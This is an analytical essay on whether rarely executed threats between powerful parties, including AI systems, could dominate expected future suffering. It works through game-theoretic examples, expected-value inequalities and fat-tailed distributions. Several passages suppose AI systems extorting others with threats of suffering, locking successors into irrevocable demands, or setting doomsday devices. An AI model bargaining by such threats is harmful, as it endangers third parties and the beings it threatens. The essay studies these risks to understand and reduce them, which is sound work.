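# Whether rarely executed threats still dominate expected suffering when the stakes are astronomical

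## Threats, executed threats and expected suffering

Some researchers who study the long-run future worry that powerful AI systems, or the people and states that command them, will bargain by threatening to cause suffering. Sceptics answer that a capable party would seldom carry out such a threat, because doing so uses resources and gains nothing once the other side has refused. Those who take the worry seriously can accept most of this argument, because a civilisation spread across many galaxies would command enormous resources, some of which could go into causing suffering. If the amounts are large enough, even rarely executed threats might outweigh every other source of future suffering.

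Mikhail Samin argues in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that smart agents probably won't threaten each other at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022) considers a broader version of this idea, that any AI system capable enough to fight a costly conflict might also be capable enough to avoid it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do.) By contrast, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill write in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that even small risks of executed threats can easily eat into the expected value of a future in which many groups bargain. They add that they have not looked into the issue closely, so their remark is more a reason to examine the argument than to accept it.

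### The terms

A threat is a commitment by one party, the threatener, to harm a target unless the target gives something up. The threat is executed if the threatener inflicts the harm, usually after the target has refused.

The sceptic's argument concerns threats that, if carried out, would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never threatened anyone. Many unwelcome warnings are not of this kind. One reader of Samin's post gives the example of a bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank wants the house or the money, so repossession serves its interests whether or not the warning changed anyone's behaviour.

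The execution rate is the share of encounters between powerful parties that end in an executed threat. Encounters without any threat count too, so the rate can be low because hardly anyone makes threats or because targets nearly always give in. Targets fare very differently in these two cases, but counting executed threats doesn't distinguish them.

Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) gives two definitions of an s-risk, or suffering risk. The first, repeated from an earlier essay, is the risk that an event will cause enough suffering to be significant on a cosmic scale, which Baumann judges by comparing it with all the suffering we should expect in the future. The second is suffering on an astronomical scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. An event could meet the second definition but not the first. For example (the numbers are invented), an event might cause a thousand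 times as much suffering as Earth's whole history and still be insignificant by the first definition, if the future is going to contain a billion times as much anyway. The first definition is the one that bears on whether threats dominate expected suffering, because it compares one source of suffering with all the rest.

That comparison uses expected values. Suppose a cyclist leaves a $600 bicycle unlocked outside a shop, and the chance of theft is 1 in 20. The expected loss is $600 × 1/20, or $30. The cyclist will lose either $600 or nothing, but someone who took this gamble many times would lose about $30 each time on average. Disvalue is how bad an outcome is on a given moral view, which on many views depends chiefly on how much suffering the outcome contains. Expected disvalue is calculated in the same way as the expected loss, by multiplying the disvalue of each possible outcome by its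 probability and adding up the products.

### Alice's button

The standard small example comes from Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys everything Bob owns, but pressing it costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000. This can end in three ways.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has | Together |
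|---|---|---|---|
| Bob yields | $11,000 | $9,000 | $20,000 |
| Nothing happens | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Alice carries out the threat | $9,500 | $0 | $9,500 |

"Nothing happens" covers two cases: Alice never makes the threat, or Bob refuses and Alice doesn't carry it out. When Bob yields, he pays Alice $1,000 and nothing is destroyed. When Alice presses the button, $10,500 is destroyed, and both of them end up with less than in either of the other rows.

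Alice first decides whether to threaten, then Bob decides whether to pay, and if he refuses, Alice decides whether to press. By then she can no longer get the $1,000. She will have $10,000 if she doesn't press and $9,500 if she does, so she has no reason to press. If Bob can see this, he will refuse, and if Alice can see that he will refuse, she may as well not threaten him.

Alice can get around the problem by committing herself in advance. Suppose she builds a device that presses the button automatically unless she receives $1,000, and lets Bob inspect it. Bob now has to choose between $9,000 and nothing, so he pays. He is worse off, but the button still isn't pressed. The core of the sceptic's case is that neither version reaches the bottom row of the table as long as each party knows what the other will do.

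In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls carrying out threats inefficient, a term economists also use for wars, because the threatener uses resources to cause the harm and may also face retaliation or legal action. An outcome is inefficient when another available outcome would have been better for everyone involved.

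Clifton illustrates the inefficiency of war with a case from the political scientist Robert Powell. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each of them. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* by fighting. War is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they agree on *p*, they could instead hold a lottery with the same odds, which is worth *pd* to the first and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second, so each side avoids losing *c*. A war between rational parties therefore needs some special explanation, and so does an executed threat.

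Baumann also offers three rules of thumb for when a threat like Alice's is worth making. First, the threatener should stand to gain more than it risks losing. Alice could gain $1,000 and lose $500, a ratio of 2. Second, the target should lose less by yielding than the further amount it would lose if the threatener went ahead. For Bob, these amounts are $1,000 and $9,000. Third, the threat should hurt the target much more than the threatener, and here the ratio is 20 to 1. A threat that fails any one of these tests is a poor one. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, the first ratio would drop to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, paying would be almost as bad for Bob as losing everything, so he might as well refuse.

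Targets can deliberately make the ratios worse for the threatener. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it in reply, pressing her own button costs Alice $2,500 in total, and her ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4. This makes the threat much less attractive, but it also makes an execution worse if one happens anyway, since Bob's total loss rises to $11,000 (Baumann lets him go into debt).

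### How the harm can happen anyway

The argument above assumed that Alice and Bob each know what the other will do. Without that knowledge, two sensible decisions can lead to an executed threat.

Suppose Alice has already set up her automatic device but doesn't know whether Bob will pay. She gains $1,000 if he does and loses $500 if he doesn't, so she breaks even on average if the chance that he pays is one in three. At 40%, the threat is a good bet for her, even though she will probably end up destroying his money. Bob isn't sure that the device is real. Paying costs him $1,000 for certain and a real device would cost him $10,000, so refusing is the better bet if he thinks the chance that it is real is below 10%. Bob can therefore lose everything even if both of them reason correctly from what they know.

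The obvious remedy is for each party to reveal its private information. In a later essay, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that AI systems might do this far better than people can, for instance by making copies of themselves for the other side to inspect. But a party may have a weakness that it cannot safely reveal, and for very complex systems the only way to learn how willing they are to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of them. Early on, AI systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another properly.

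Commitments made in advance are a second way that threats can come to be executed. Threats need such commitments, because without one Alice would back down at the last step. But if she can't revoke the commitment, she must carry out the threat even when it has failed to persuade. Clifton's 2020 agenda compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Each has a reason to throw the steering wheel out of the window, early and in plain sight, so that the other has to swerve. If both do this, they crash, even if each would now like to turn. Clifton calls the rush to commit first a "commitment race".

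More reliable commitments would let parties sign binding treaties, including an agreement to accept the result of Powell's lottery even if they lose. But they could also embolden parties to commit to threats more often, and Clifton thinks total losses from conflict could rise as a result.

The table leaves out reputation. If Alice expects to make demands of other people later, pressing the button shows them that she carries out her threats. If that would bring her more than $500 in future payments, she has a reason to press it even without any device. If paying Alice invites others to threaten Bob, yielding costs him more than $1,000. Baumann considers terrorists who hold an American journalist and demand $1 million from a government with a public policy of never paying ransom. The government announced the policy partly to make giving in embarrassing, and the kidnappers may want the next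 government to believe their threats. Both sides have reasons to hold firm, and the journalist dies as a result. Baumann guesses, with little confidence, that a reputation for carrying out threats does the threatener more harm than good in most cases.

Finally, two parties can make incompatible commitments. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems dividing a contested resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, and both may do so before either can verify what the other has done. Each may prefer a commitment it cannot revoke to one it would drop on discovering a clash, because others can exploit an AI that will back down by demanding more. In another of the agenda's examples, one party demands 50% no matter what, while its opponent demands 80% and has a doomsday device set to go off if the demand is refused, so the device goes off.

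These thought experiments establish only that capable parties could end up here. Samin's post replies that a target can yield at random, with a probability just low enough that threatening it is worse than accepting a fair split. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way and loses 100 in a crash, while a fair split is worth 2. If the target gives way 97% of the time, the aggressive driver gets slightly less than 2 on average. Anyone who knows this will do better by accepting the fair split, so the threats should stop.

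The policy works against a threatener that responds to incentives, but against one that has committed itself regardless of incentives, it produces a crash 3% of the time. A commenter on the post questions whether threateners would respond as Samin hopes. The target wants to fix its policy first and have the threatener adapt to it, but the threatener wants the reverse. Targets may have some advantage, such as their ability to cooperate with one another, but threateners may have advantages too. Until somebody shows that the targets' advantages outweigh the threateners', Samin's argument gives a good reason to expect few executed threats and a much weaker reason to expect none.

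### Why the harm could be suffering

Alice would get no pleasure from using her button to destroy Bob's money. She chose his money because he wants to keep it. The same reasoning can lead someone to threaten to cause suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a Bob who cares a great deal about animals and an Alice who doesn't care about them at all. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he hands over resources. She has no wish to see the animals suffer, and if Bob cared about old buildings instead, she would threaten those.

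Some parties might want the harm itself. Clifton discusses pure spite, where an agent acts as though its goal were to make another agent's life go as badly as possible, and considers this unlikely. Milder spite still matters because it makes an agent less reluctant to carry out a threat. But threats are a worry even without spite, as long as the target cares strongly about suffering and the threatener is willing to exploit that.

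A threatener may care little about suffering itself, as a proposed defence called surrogate goals illustrates. Designers would build an AI to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as running simulations of clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against something its overseers value, such as animal welfare. If this works, the threatener has just as much leverage by threatening to simulate clouds and can leave animals alone. Without such a defence, the threatener would target whatever the overseers value most.

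Shared values offer some protection because, as Baumann points out, a given threat is more likely to hurt the threatener too when people have many values in common. The exposed targets are those who care about beings that other powerful parties ignore, perhaps animals or artificial minds. Those beings have no part in the bargaining and nothing to concede. Threats involving them can also do more harm. Bob could never lose more than the $10,000 he owned, or a little more with his own button. A threat to create suffering minds has no such limit, and the damage can grow with whatever resources the threatener is prepared to spend.

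## How a low execution rate can produce a large expected loss, and what it must outweigh

Written out in full, the reply to the sceptic goes like this:

1. Powerful parties will seldom carry out large threats, but the chance that some of them will is above zero.
2. A threatener that does so may use a noticeable share of the resources of a civilisation spread across many galaxies.
3. Suffering that someone creates in order to hurt a target is far worse, per unit of resources, than suffering that arises as a by-product.
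4. The way to compare sources of suffering is by their expected disvalue.
5. All the other sources of future suffering, taken together, have a lower expected disvalue.

Executed threats therefore account for most expected suffering.

A tiny probability multiplied by billions of galaxies gives a large expected loss, but other kinds of suffering may extend over the same galaxies. To show that executed threats account for most expected suffering, a defender of the argument must also estimate how much suffering those other kinds would involve.

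### Rates and probabilities

Suppose that powerful parties meet a billion times over the whole future, and that one encounter in a million ends in an executed threat. The expected number of executed threats is then 1,000. These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are only illustrations.

The chance of at least one execution depends on how the encounters are related. If they are independent and the execution rate is *r*, a single encounter ends without an execution with probability 1 − *r*, and all *N* encounters do with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. The chance of at least one execution is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. With a rate of one in a million, that chance is about 0.1% for a thousand encounters, about 63% for a million, and almost exactly 100% for a billion.

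The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applies the same formula to human extinction in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Because a small risk becomes a near certainty if it recurs often enough, the risk of extinction in each century would have to be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting ten million centuries.

Encounters between powerful parties may be far from independent, though. If most of the parties are AI systems built from a few designs, many of them will bargain in the same way. The sceptic's argument is itself a source of correlation, since it concerns capable parties in general. If it is sound, it holds for nearly every encounter, and if it has a flaw, the flaw will probably show up in a great many of them. Here are four ways in which a billion encounters might be related:

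| Illustrative case | Expected executions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All encounters are independent, with a rate of one in a million | 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 99% credence that the rate is zero, 1% that it is one in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1,000 blocs of a million encounters, each bloc behaving as one | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| All encounters behave as one | 1,000 | One in a million |

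The average number of executions is the same in every case, because correlation does not affect it. A thoughtful sceptic's view is probably closest to the case with 99% credence in a rate of zero. Such a person expects 1,000 executions on average but is nearly sure that there will be none. The difference between the cases should interest people who are reluctant to act on tiny probabilities, though anyone who ranks risks purely by expected disvalue can ignore it.

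More encounters don't automatically mean more harm, because a billion encounters can't each involve the whole cosmos. Suppose each involves a billionth of all resources, and an executed threat uses a tenth of its encounter's share. If one threat in a million is executed, the thousand executions use one ten-millionth of all resources. If instead there is a one in a million chance that every threat is executed, and otherwise none is, the expected share is the same. Dividing the future into more encounters makes at least one execution more likely, but each execution smaller.

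The expected share could still rise with the number of parties if the number of threats grew in proportion. Fin Moorhouse suggests something similar in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025). He says there may be particular ways to bring about a lot of disvalue, so the expected quantity of bad things could grow with the number of actors, much as the quantity of good things does.

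### Threats and incidental suffering

Incidental suffering is a side effect of someone pursuing another goal. Factory farming is the obvious present-day example. Humans slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay for Forethought, and hardly anyone involved wants the birds to suffer. A spacefaring civilisation might treat digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers) with similar indifference if it found them useful as workers.

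The comparison needs three quantities for each source of suffering:

| | Executed threats | Incidental suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it happens on a large scale | *p* | *q* |
| Share of all resources that then go into it | *φ* | *γ* |
| Severity per unit of resources | *s* | *t* |

Here *p* is the probability that large threats are executed at all. As the billion encounters showed, it can be very different from the execution rate. If *R* stands for all the resources the civilisation has, the expected disvalue of executed threats is *p* × *φR* × *s*, and that of incidental suffering is *q* × *γR* × *t*. *R* appears in both, so it cancels. Threats dominate when

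*pφs* > *qγt*.

Suppose large-scale incidental suffering has a 10% probability (*q*) and would use 1% of resources (*γ*) if it happened, while executed threats would use only 0.1% (*φ*). The two sources have the same expected disvalue when *p* equals (*qγ*/*φ*) × (*s*/*t*). With these figures, *qγ*/*φ* is 1, so the break-even value of *p* depends only on how much worse a unit of threatened suffering is than a unit of incidental suffering.

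| *s*/*t* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | One in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | One in 100,000 |

If a unit of each were equally bad, executed threats could never dominate here, because they use a tenth of the resources. If threatened suffering were 100,000 times worse, executed threats would dominate at any probability above one in 100,000. The result depends mostly on *s*/*t*, which nobody has measured.

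There is some reason to expect executed threats to cause much more severe suffering than incidental harms do. A threatener chooses a harm because the target hates it, whereas a factory farm causes suffering as a by-product of producing cheap meat, and the farmer gains nothing by adding more. If severity has a fat tail, a few extreme cases could also pull the average far above the typical case. But a target may care about something other than suffering, or may give way to a fairly mild threat, and the general contrast between malice and indifference is not enough to show that executed threats would be 100,000 times worse rather than just worse.

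The evidence for incidental suffering is also much better, because such suffering already happens on an enormous scale. A reader who thinks it is likely to spread might raise *q* from 10% to 50% and *γ* from 1% to 5%. With *s*/*t* at 1,000, the break-even *p* then rises from one in 1,000 to one in 40. Executed threats could still dominate, but only if they were no longer rare.

The inequality is easy to misuse when the quantities are uncertain. Thorstad criticises a cost-effectiveness model of biological catastrophes by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for multiplying separate estimates of the average number of catastrophes and the average number of future lives at stake. These quantities are related, because a future with many catastrophes will contain fewer lives. The same mistake can exaggerate the importance of threats. Suppose that two kinds of future are equally likely. In one,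 *p* is 2% and *s*/*t* is 100. In the other, *p* is 0.02% and *s*/*t* is 10,000. The product of *p* and *s*/*t* is 2 in both, so its average is 2. But the average *p* is about 1% and the average *s*/*t* is 5,050. Multiplying these averages gives about 51, which overstates the importance of threats by a factor of about 25.

### What astronomical scale adds

Because *R* cancels, the argument loses what looks like its strongest part. A civilisation with a billion times more resources could carry out threats a billion times larger and run a billion times more factory farms. As long as each of these sources of suffering uses a roughly constant share of resources, their ratio stays the same.

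Astronomical scale can make even unlikely threats outweigh harms that don't grow with the civilisation. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, the series that includes his essay with Moorhouse, estimates that Earth's descendants could reach about 10^22 stars. If executed threats used 0.1% of these, they would fill 10^19 star systems. Even if the probability of that were one in a trillion, the expected amount would be ten million star systems' worth of suffering. No problem that stays on Earth comes close to this. But in the worked example, incidental suffering has an expected extent of 10^19 star systems, so it also far exceeds any problem confined to Earth. The size of the cosmos is therefore a reason to take both more seriously, but it doesn't determine which is larger.

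The cancelling also assumes that threats take up a share of resources. A threatener might need only a thousand star systems to frighten any target, however large the civilisation becomes. Threats would then matter less relative to incidental suffering as the civilisation grew, because they would stay the same size while incidental suffering increased. Scale would favour threats only if they took a growing share of resources as the civilisation expanded, which needs a separate argument.

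### Threats and good outcomes

Executed threats could account for most of the suffering in a future that is still wonderful, because that future might contain very little suffering. Whether they could spoil the future as a whole depends on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones.

Suppose one unit of resources spent on something bad cancels the value of *k* units spent on something good. If a share *f* of all resources goes into executed threats and the rest into good things, the future is worth (1 − *f*) − *kf*, where 1 is the value of a future with no executed threats. The future's value is zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*).

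| *k* | Share *f* at which the future is worth nothing | The same, if the rest of the future achieves 10% of its potential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |

MacAskill considers a case where executed threats use 1% of resources. If goods and bads weigh equally, the future loses only 2% of its value, 1% because those resources produce nothing good and 1% because they produce something bad. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the future's net value is slightly negative.

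The last column drops the assumption that everyone else uses their resources perfectly. MacAskill's best guess, given in the summary of his essay with Moorhouse, is that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of what it could be. He sets s-risks aside in that passage, which he calls "a big caveat". If the rest of the future achieves a tenth of its potential, there is about a tenth as much good for executed threats to cancel, so the share needed to cancel it falls roughly tenfold.

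The size of *k* depends on how much suffering matters morally and how few resources someone needs to produce it. MacAskill's draft estimate, which allows for uncertainty between moral views, gives bads around 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If both took the same resources to produce, executed threats would have to use between 9% and 20% of all resources to cancel an otherwise perfect future. But if intense suffering also took only a tenth of the resources needed for equally intense happiness, a moral weight of 10 would give a *k* of 100, and 1% of resources would be enough.

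These losses assume that the threats are executed, so the expected loss is the loss multiplied by the probability *p* that they are. With *φ* at 0.1% and *k* at 10,000, executed threats would wipe out the expected value of the future if *p* were about 10%. If *p* were one in 1,000, the probability at which threats matched incidental suffering in the earlier example, they would reduce that value by about 1%. So a person could consistently believe that executed threats are the largest source of expected suffering and that they only slightly reduce the expected value of the future. People with strongly suffering-focused views will care mainly about the first belief, and others may care more about the second.

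### Moorhouse and MacAskill on threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how people with different moral views might get most of what they want by trading. For instance, environmentalists could keep the Earth as it is while utilitarians settled distant galaxies. But Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that threats could destroy most of the value of such futures, or even make them worse than extinction.

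They give several reasons why a small share of resources might do so much damage. Bads may matter more than goods, or take far fewer resources to produce. Or there may be a limit to how good a future can be but no comparable limit to how bad.

On a linear view of value, twice as many flourishing worlds are twice as good. This leads to odd preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. On a linear view, the gamble is vastly more valuable, because the best futures would fill so many more star systems. One way to avoid this is to treat value as bounded, so that each further good thing adds less than the one before and the total never passes some ceiling.

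Someone with a bounded view must also decide when to apply the ceiling. They can aggregate jointly, by subtracting the bads from the goods and then applying the bounded scale to what remains, or separately, by applying the scale to the goods and to the bads and then adding the results.

The two methods can rank the same futures differently. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, one future contains 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, and another contains 5 units of good and nothing bad. For illustration, let *x* units of good be worth *x*/(1 + *x*), which can never reach 1, and let bads count the same way in the negative. The purely good future is worth 0.83 on either method. The mixed future is worth 0.90 if the bads are subtracted before scaling, so it ranks higher. If goods and bads are scaled separately, it is worth 0.91 − 0.50, or 0.41, so it ranks lower. This is because the single unit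 of bad subtracts 0.50, while the extra 5 units of good add only 0.08.

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of future resources. For each of these views, they ask whether trade would still lead to a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

| How value works | If bads don't weigh heavily | If bads weigh heavily |
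|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, aggregated jointly | Likely | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, aggregated separately, with a similar or greater limit on bads | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at most | Unlikely |
| Bounded above, aggregated separately, with no limit on bads or a very distant one | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded | Uncertain | Unlikely |

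Threats explain only part of the pessimism in this table. Unbounded views do poorly even without threats, because people who each want as many galaxies as possible, for very particular uses, have little to offer one another. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if threats were prevented, trade would fall short only on the linear views.

When goods and bads are aggregated separately, even a tiny share of bads can keep a future from being mostly great. Suppose a utopia around one star is halfway to the upper limit on value, and bads have an equal and opposite limit. One star system's worth of bads is then halfway to the lower limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a civilisation spread across all 10^22 stars would fail to be mostly great if it spent just one part in 10^22 of its resources on bads.

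A lower limit also caps the loss, which is a problem for the defender of the threats argument. If a single star system of suffering gets halfway to the worst possible score, a thousand galaxies of it can't be more than twice as bad, so huge scale does little to make up for a tiny probability. If the chance that threats are executed is one in a million, the expected loss from them is at most a millionth of the distance to the limit, and any incidental suffering would already have used up much of that distance.

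Moorhouse and MacAskill find a lower limit implausible because further suffering would hardly count near it. On a view that aggregates goods and bads separately, it could then be right to add any amount of suffering in exchange for a small quantity of good. They also doubt the joint method, on which threats do the least harm. On that method, a future with a million galaxies of bads, balanced by enough galaxies of goods, can become mostly great when someone adds one utopia around one star. If both criticisms are right, the remaining bounded views are those on which threats do the most harm.

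Moorhouse and MacAskill are pessimistic even if every target gives in and no threat is executed, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others and so could lose most of their resources to extortion. A legal system might prevent this, but they aren't sure that all the parties would agree to one or that it would last. Existing laws against blackmail and duress don't rule out every threat that would destroy value, which Moorhouse and MacAskill take as a sign that it may be hard to define which threats to prohibit.

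Their discussion deserves limited weight, partly because they had not studied threats closely and had little public writing to draw on. People are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about threats can sometimes make threats more likely. More importantly, the table assumes that executed threats use a meaningful share of resources. It shows how much would be lost in that case but doesn't estimate how likely the case is.

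MacAskill doesn't treat the danger as decisive either. In the introduction to the series, he suspects that work to improve good futures is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, though he is far from certain. He gives bads only modestly more weight than goods, expects people to create bad things less often than they pass up good ones, and thinks it is hard to find anything that reliably reduces s-risks. The last reason concerns what people can usefully do, so someone could accept it and still think that threats dominate expected suffering.

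### When vast suffering is comparatively small

One objection is that the label "s-risk" makes threats sound more important than they are. If the definition compares suffering only with Earth's past, an executed threat can easily qualify while hardly affecting the civilisation in which it occurs. A threatener might fill a single star system with suffering minds. That would be an unprecedented horror, but it would use only one part in 10^22 of the available resources. The same share of $400 trillion, in a world with that much wealth, is about four millionths of a cent.

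Some researchers use the term more strictly. One, replying to *Question about terminology for lesser x-risks and s-risks* on the Effective Altruism Forum, generally reserves it for astronomical suffering that is enough to make the value of the future negative. Executed threats would have to take more than 1/(1 + *k*) of all resources to meet that standard, with *k* as defined above. On a linear view, the single star system falls far short of this unless *k* is around 10^22.

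Showing that an executed threat would be an s-risk in the looser sense does not show that threats dominate expected suffering, so the objection is right about the label. But a defender can compare *pφs* with *qγt* without using the term "s-risk", and that comparison already accounts for a tiny *φ*.

The stricter usage has its own drawback, since whether something counts as an s-risk then depends on how much good there is elsewhere. The same executed threat could be an s-risk in a mediocre future but not in an excellent one, although the victims suffer just as much in both. Someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering has little reason to accept a definition that works this way.

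### How long the future lasts

The other objection is that the future may be far smaller than the argument assumes. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have estimated that the Milky Way could support 10^25 lives per century for 10^11 centuries, or 10^36 lives in all. Thorstad points out that such totals leave out the continuing risk of extinction. If that risk is 20% per century, the expected number of lives drops to 4 × 10^25. Even at 0.1%, it is only 10^28.

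Thorstad derives the general rule in a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*. If each century is worth *v* and carries a constant extinction risk *x*, the future is worth *v*(1 − *x*)/*x*. A 20% risk makes the future worth four centuries of value, and a 0.1% risk makes it worth 999 centuries.

Population growth may also be lower than expected. Thorstad cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles below replacement and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Even if humanity settles other stars, it may do so slowly. In one optimistic model, settlers move outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad supposes instead that each new colony needs a thousand years to mature before its people want to settle another star, about five light-years away. This cuts the speed by a factor of 20, and the volume of space settled by any given date by a factor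 of 8,000.

Thorstad argues against the claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, but the corrections also shrink the enormous quantities of suffering in the argument about threats. They affect the comparison with incidental suffering much less, because a shorter or emptier future reduces both kinds. If each kind arises at a steady rate for as long as civilisation lasts, the extinction risk cancels out of the comparison, just as total resources did.

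Timing could change this conclusion. Suppose incidental suffering begins at once, while large threats become possible only after 100 centuries of expansion. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, the chance of surviving that long is about 90%. If the risk is 20%, the chance is about one in five billion, and the suffering of the next few centuries would matter far more than any threat. So people who think extinction risk is high and will stay high have a good reason to doubt that rarely executed threats dominate.

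Few of those who put the present risk that high expect it to be permanent. Many accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If the risk were 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the future would be worth about 6,400 centuries instead of four. Even a 1% credence in this would raise the chance of reaching the hundredth century from one in five billion to roughly 0.6%.

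*High risk, low reward* criticizes the hypothesis on several grounds. Predictions that humanity will grow wiser lack detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety treats consumption as the source of risk, but the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. His argument also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. These are good reasons for doubt, but to dismiss large threats on grounds of timing, a person would have to be more than 99% confident that risk will stay high permanently.

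Human extinction also might not end threats. Thorstad models every existential catastrophe as human extinction, but AI systems that displaced humanity could still control vast resources and bargain with one another. The estimates of future population also leave out digital lives, and falling birth rates would not limit the number of digital minds that a threatener could create.

AI could also end the time of perils, for example by placing civilisation under a single authority capable of managing the risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. It complicates both sides of the argument about threats, because a single authority might keep civilisation going long enough to fill the galaxies, but would have few rivals that could threaten it or that it would have reason to threaten.

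## When the worst outcomes carry most of the expectation

The comparison between executed threats and incidental suffering depended mostly on *s*/*t*, how much worse a unit of threatened suffering is on average. If a few extreme cases raise that average, anyone who estimates it from ordinary examples will get a figure that is much too low.

### Fat tails

Adult heights have a thin tail. The tallest man on record stood 2.72 metres, about 60% above the average, and adding him to a crowd of a thousand people would hardly change their average height. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines an America with the same average height but a fat-tailed distribution. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring these people one by one would find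 long runs of tiny people and then, rarely, a giant who shifted the running average.

A Pareto distribution, or power law, is the standard example. The chance that an outcome exceeds *y* is (*m*/*y*)^*α*, where *m* is the smallest possible value and *α* is the Pareto index, so doubling *y* always divides this chance by 2^*α*. If *α* is 2, outcomes above 2,000 are a quarter as common as those above 1,000, just as outcomes above 20 are a quarter as common as those above 10.

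Larger outcomes are rarer, but each one adds more to the average. With an index of *α*, outcomes twice as large are 2^*α* times rarer, so each doubling in size contributes 2^(1 − *α*) times as much as the one before. At an index of 2, that is half as much, and the contributions soon become negligible. At 1.1, it is 93%, so outcomes thousands of times larger than the minimum still add substantially to the average. At exactly 1, every doubling contributes the same amount, and without an upper limit on size, the sum is infinite.

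Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive the share of the total that the largest outcomes account for. In a Pareto distribution with an index *α* above 1, the worst fraction *x* of outcomes accounts for *x*^(1 − 1/*α*) of the total. For example, if *α* is 2, the worst 1% of outcomes are those at least 10 times the minimum. The average above any threshold is *α*/(*α* − 1) times that threshold, which is double in this case, so the worst 1% average 20 times the minimum. All outcomes together average twice the minimum, so the worst 1% account for 1% × 20/2, or 10%, of the total.

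The other common candidate is the lognormal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. The logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, so moving up by one standard deviation multiplies the outcome by about 2.7 if *σ* is 1, by 7.4 if it is 2 and by 20 if it is 3. The worst fraction *x* of outcomes contributes a share Φ(*σ* − *z*) of the expectation, where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve and *z* is the point that a draw from that curve exceeds with probability *x*. For the worst 1%, *z* is about 2.33.

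### Baumann's hypothesis

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann applies these ideas to the future as a whole. His extreme outcome dominance hypothesis holds that the worst small fraction of outcomes accounts for most expected suffering. He ranks possible futures by how much suffering they contain and asks what share of the expected total comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10%. Someone might accept the hypothesis if, for example, the worst 1% accounted for more than half of the total, or the worst 5% for more than 80%.

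Baumann also suggests the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every outcome is equally bad and approaches 1 if a tiny fraction of outcomes accounts for all the expected suffering. For a Pareto distribution it is 1/(2*α* − 1), and for a lognormal it is erf(*σ*/2), where erf is the error function. He proposes 0.75 as a possible threshold. For comparison, estimates for global income lie between 0.61 and 0.68.

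| Distribution | Worst 1% carries | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, *α* = 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 81% | 0.83 |
| Pareto, *α* = 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, *α* = 2 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 0.33 |
| Lognormal, *σ* = 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, *σ* = 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, *σ* = 3 | 75% | 91% | 96% | 0.97 |

The measures can conflict. A lognormal distribution with a *σ* of 2 easily passes the Gini test, but its worst 1% of outcomes account for well under half of the expected suffering. A high Gini coefficient may mean only that most futures contain very little suffering and a fairly broad group of bad ones contains the rest.

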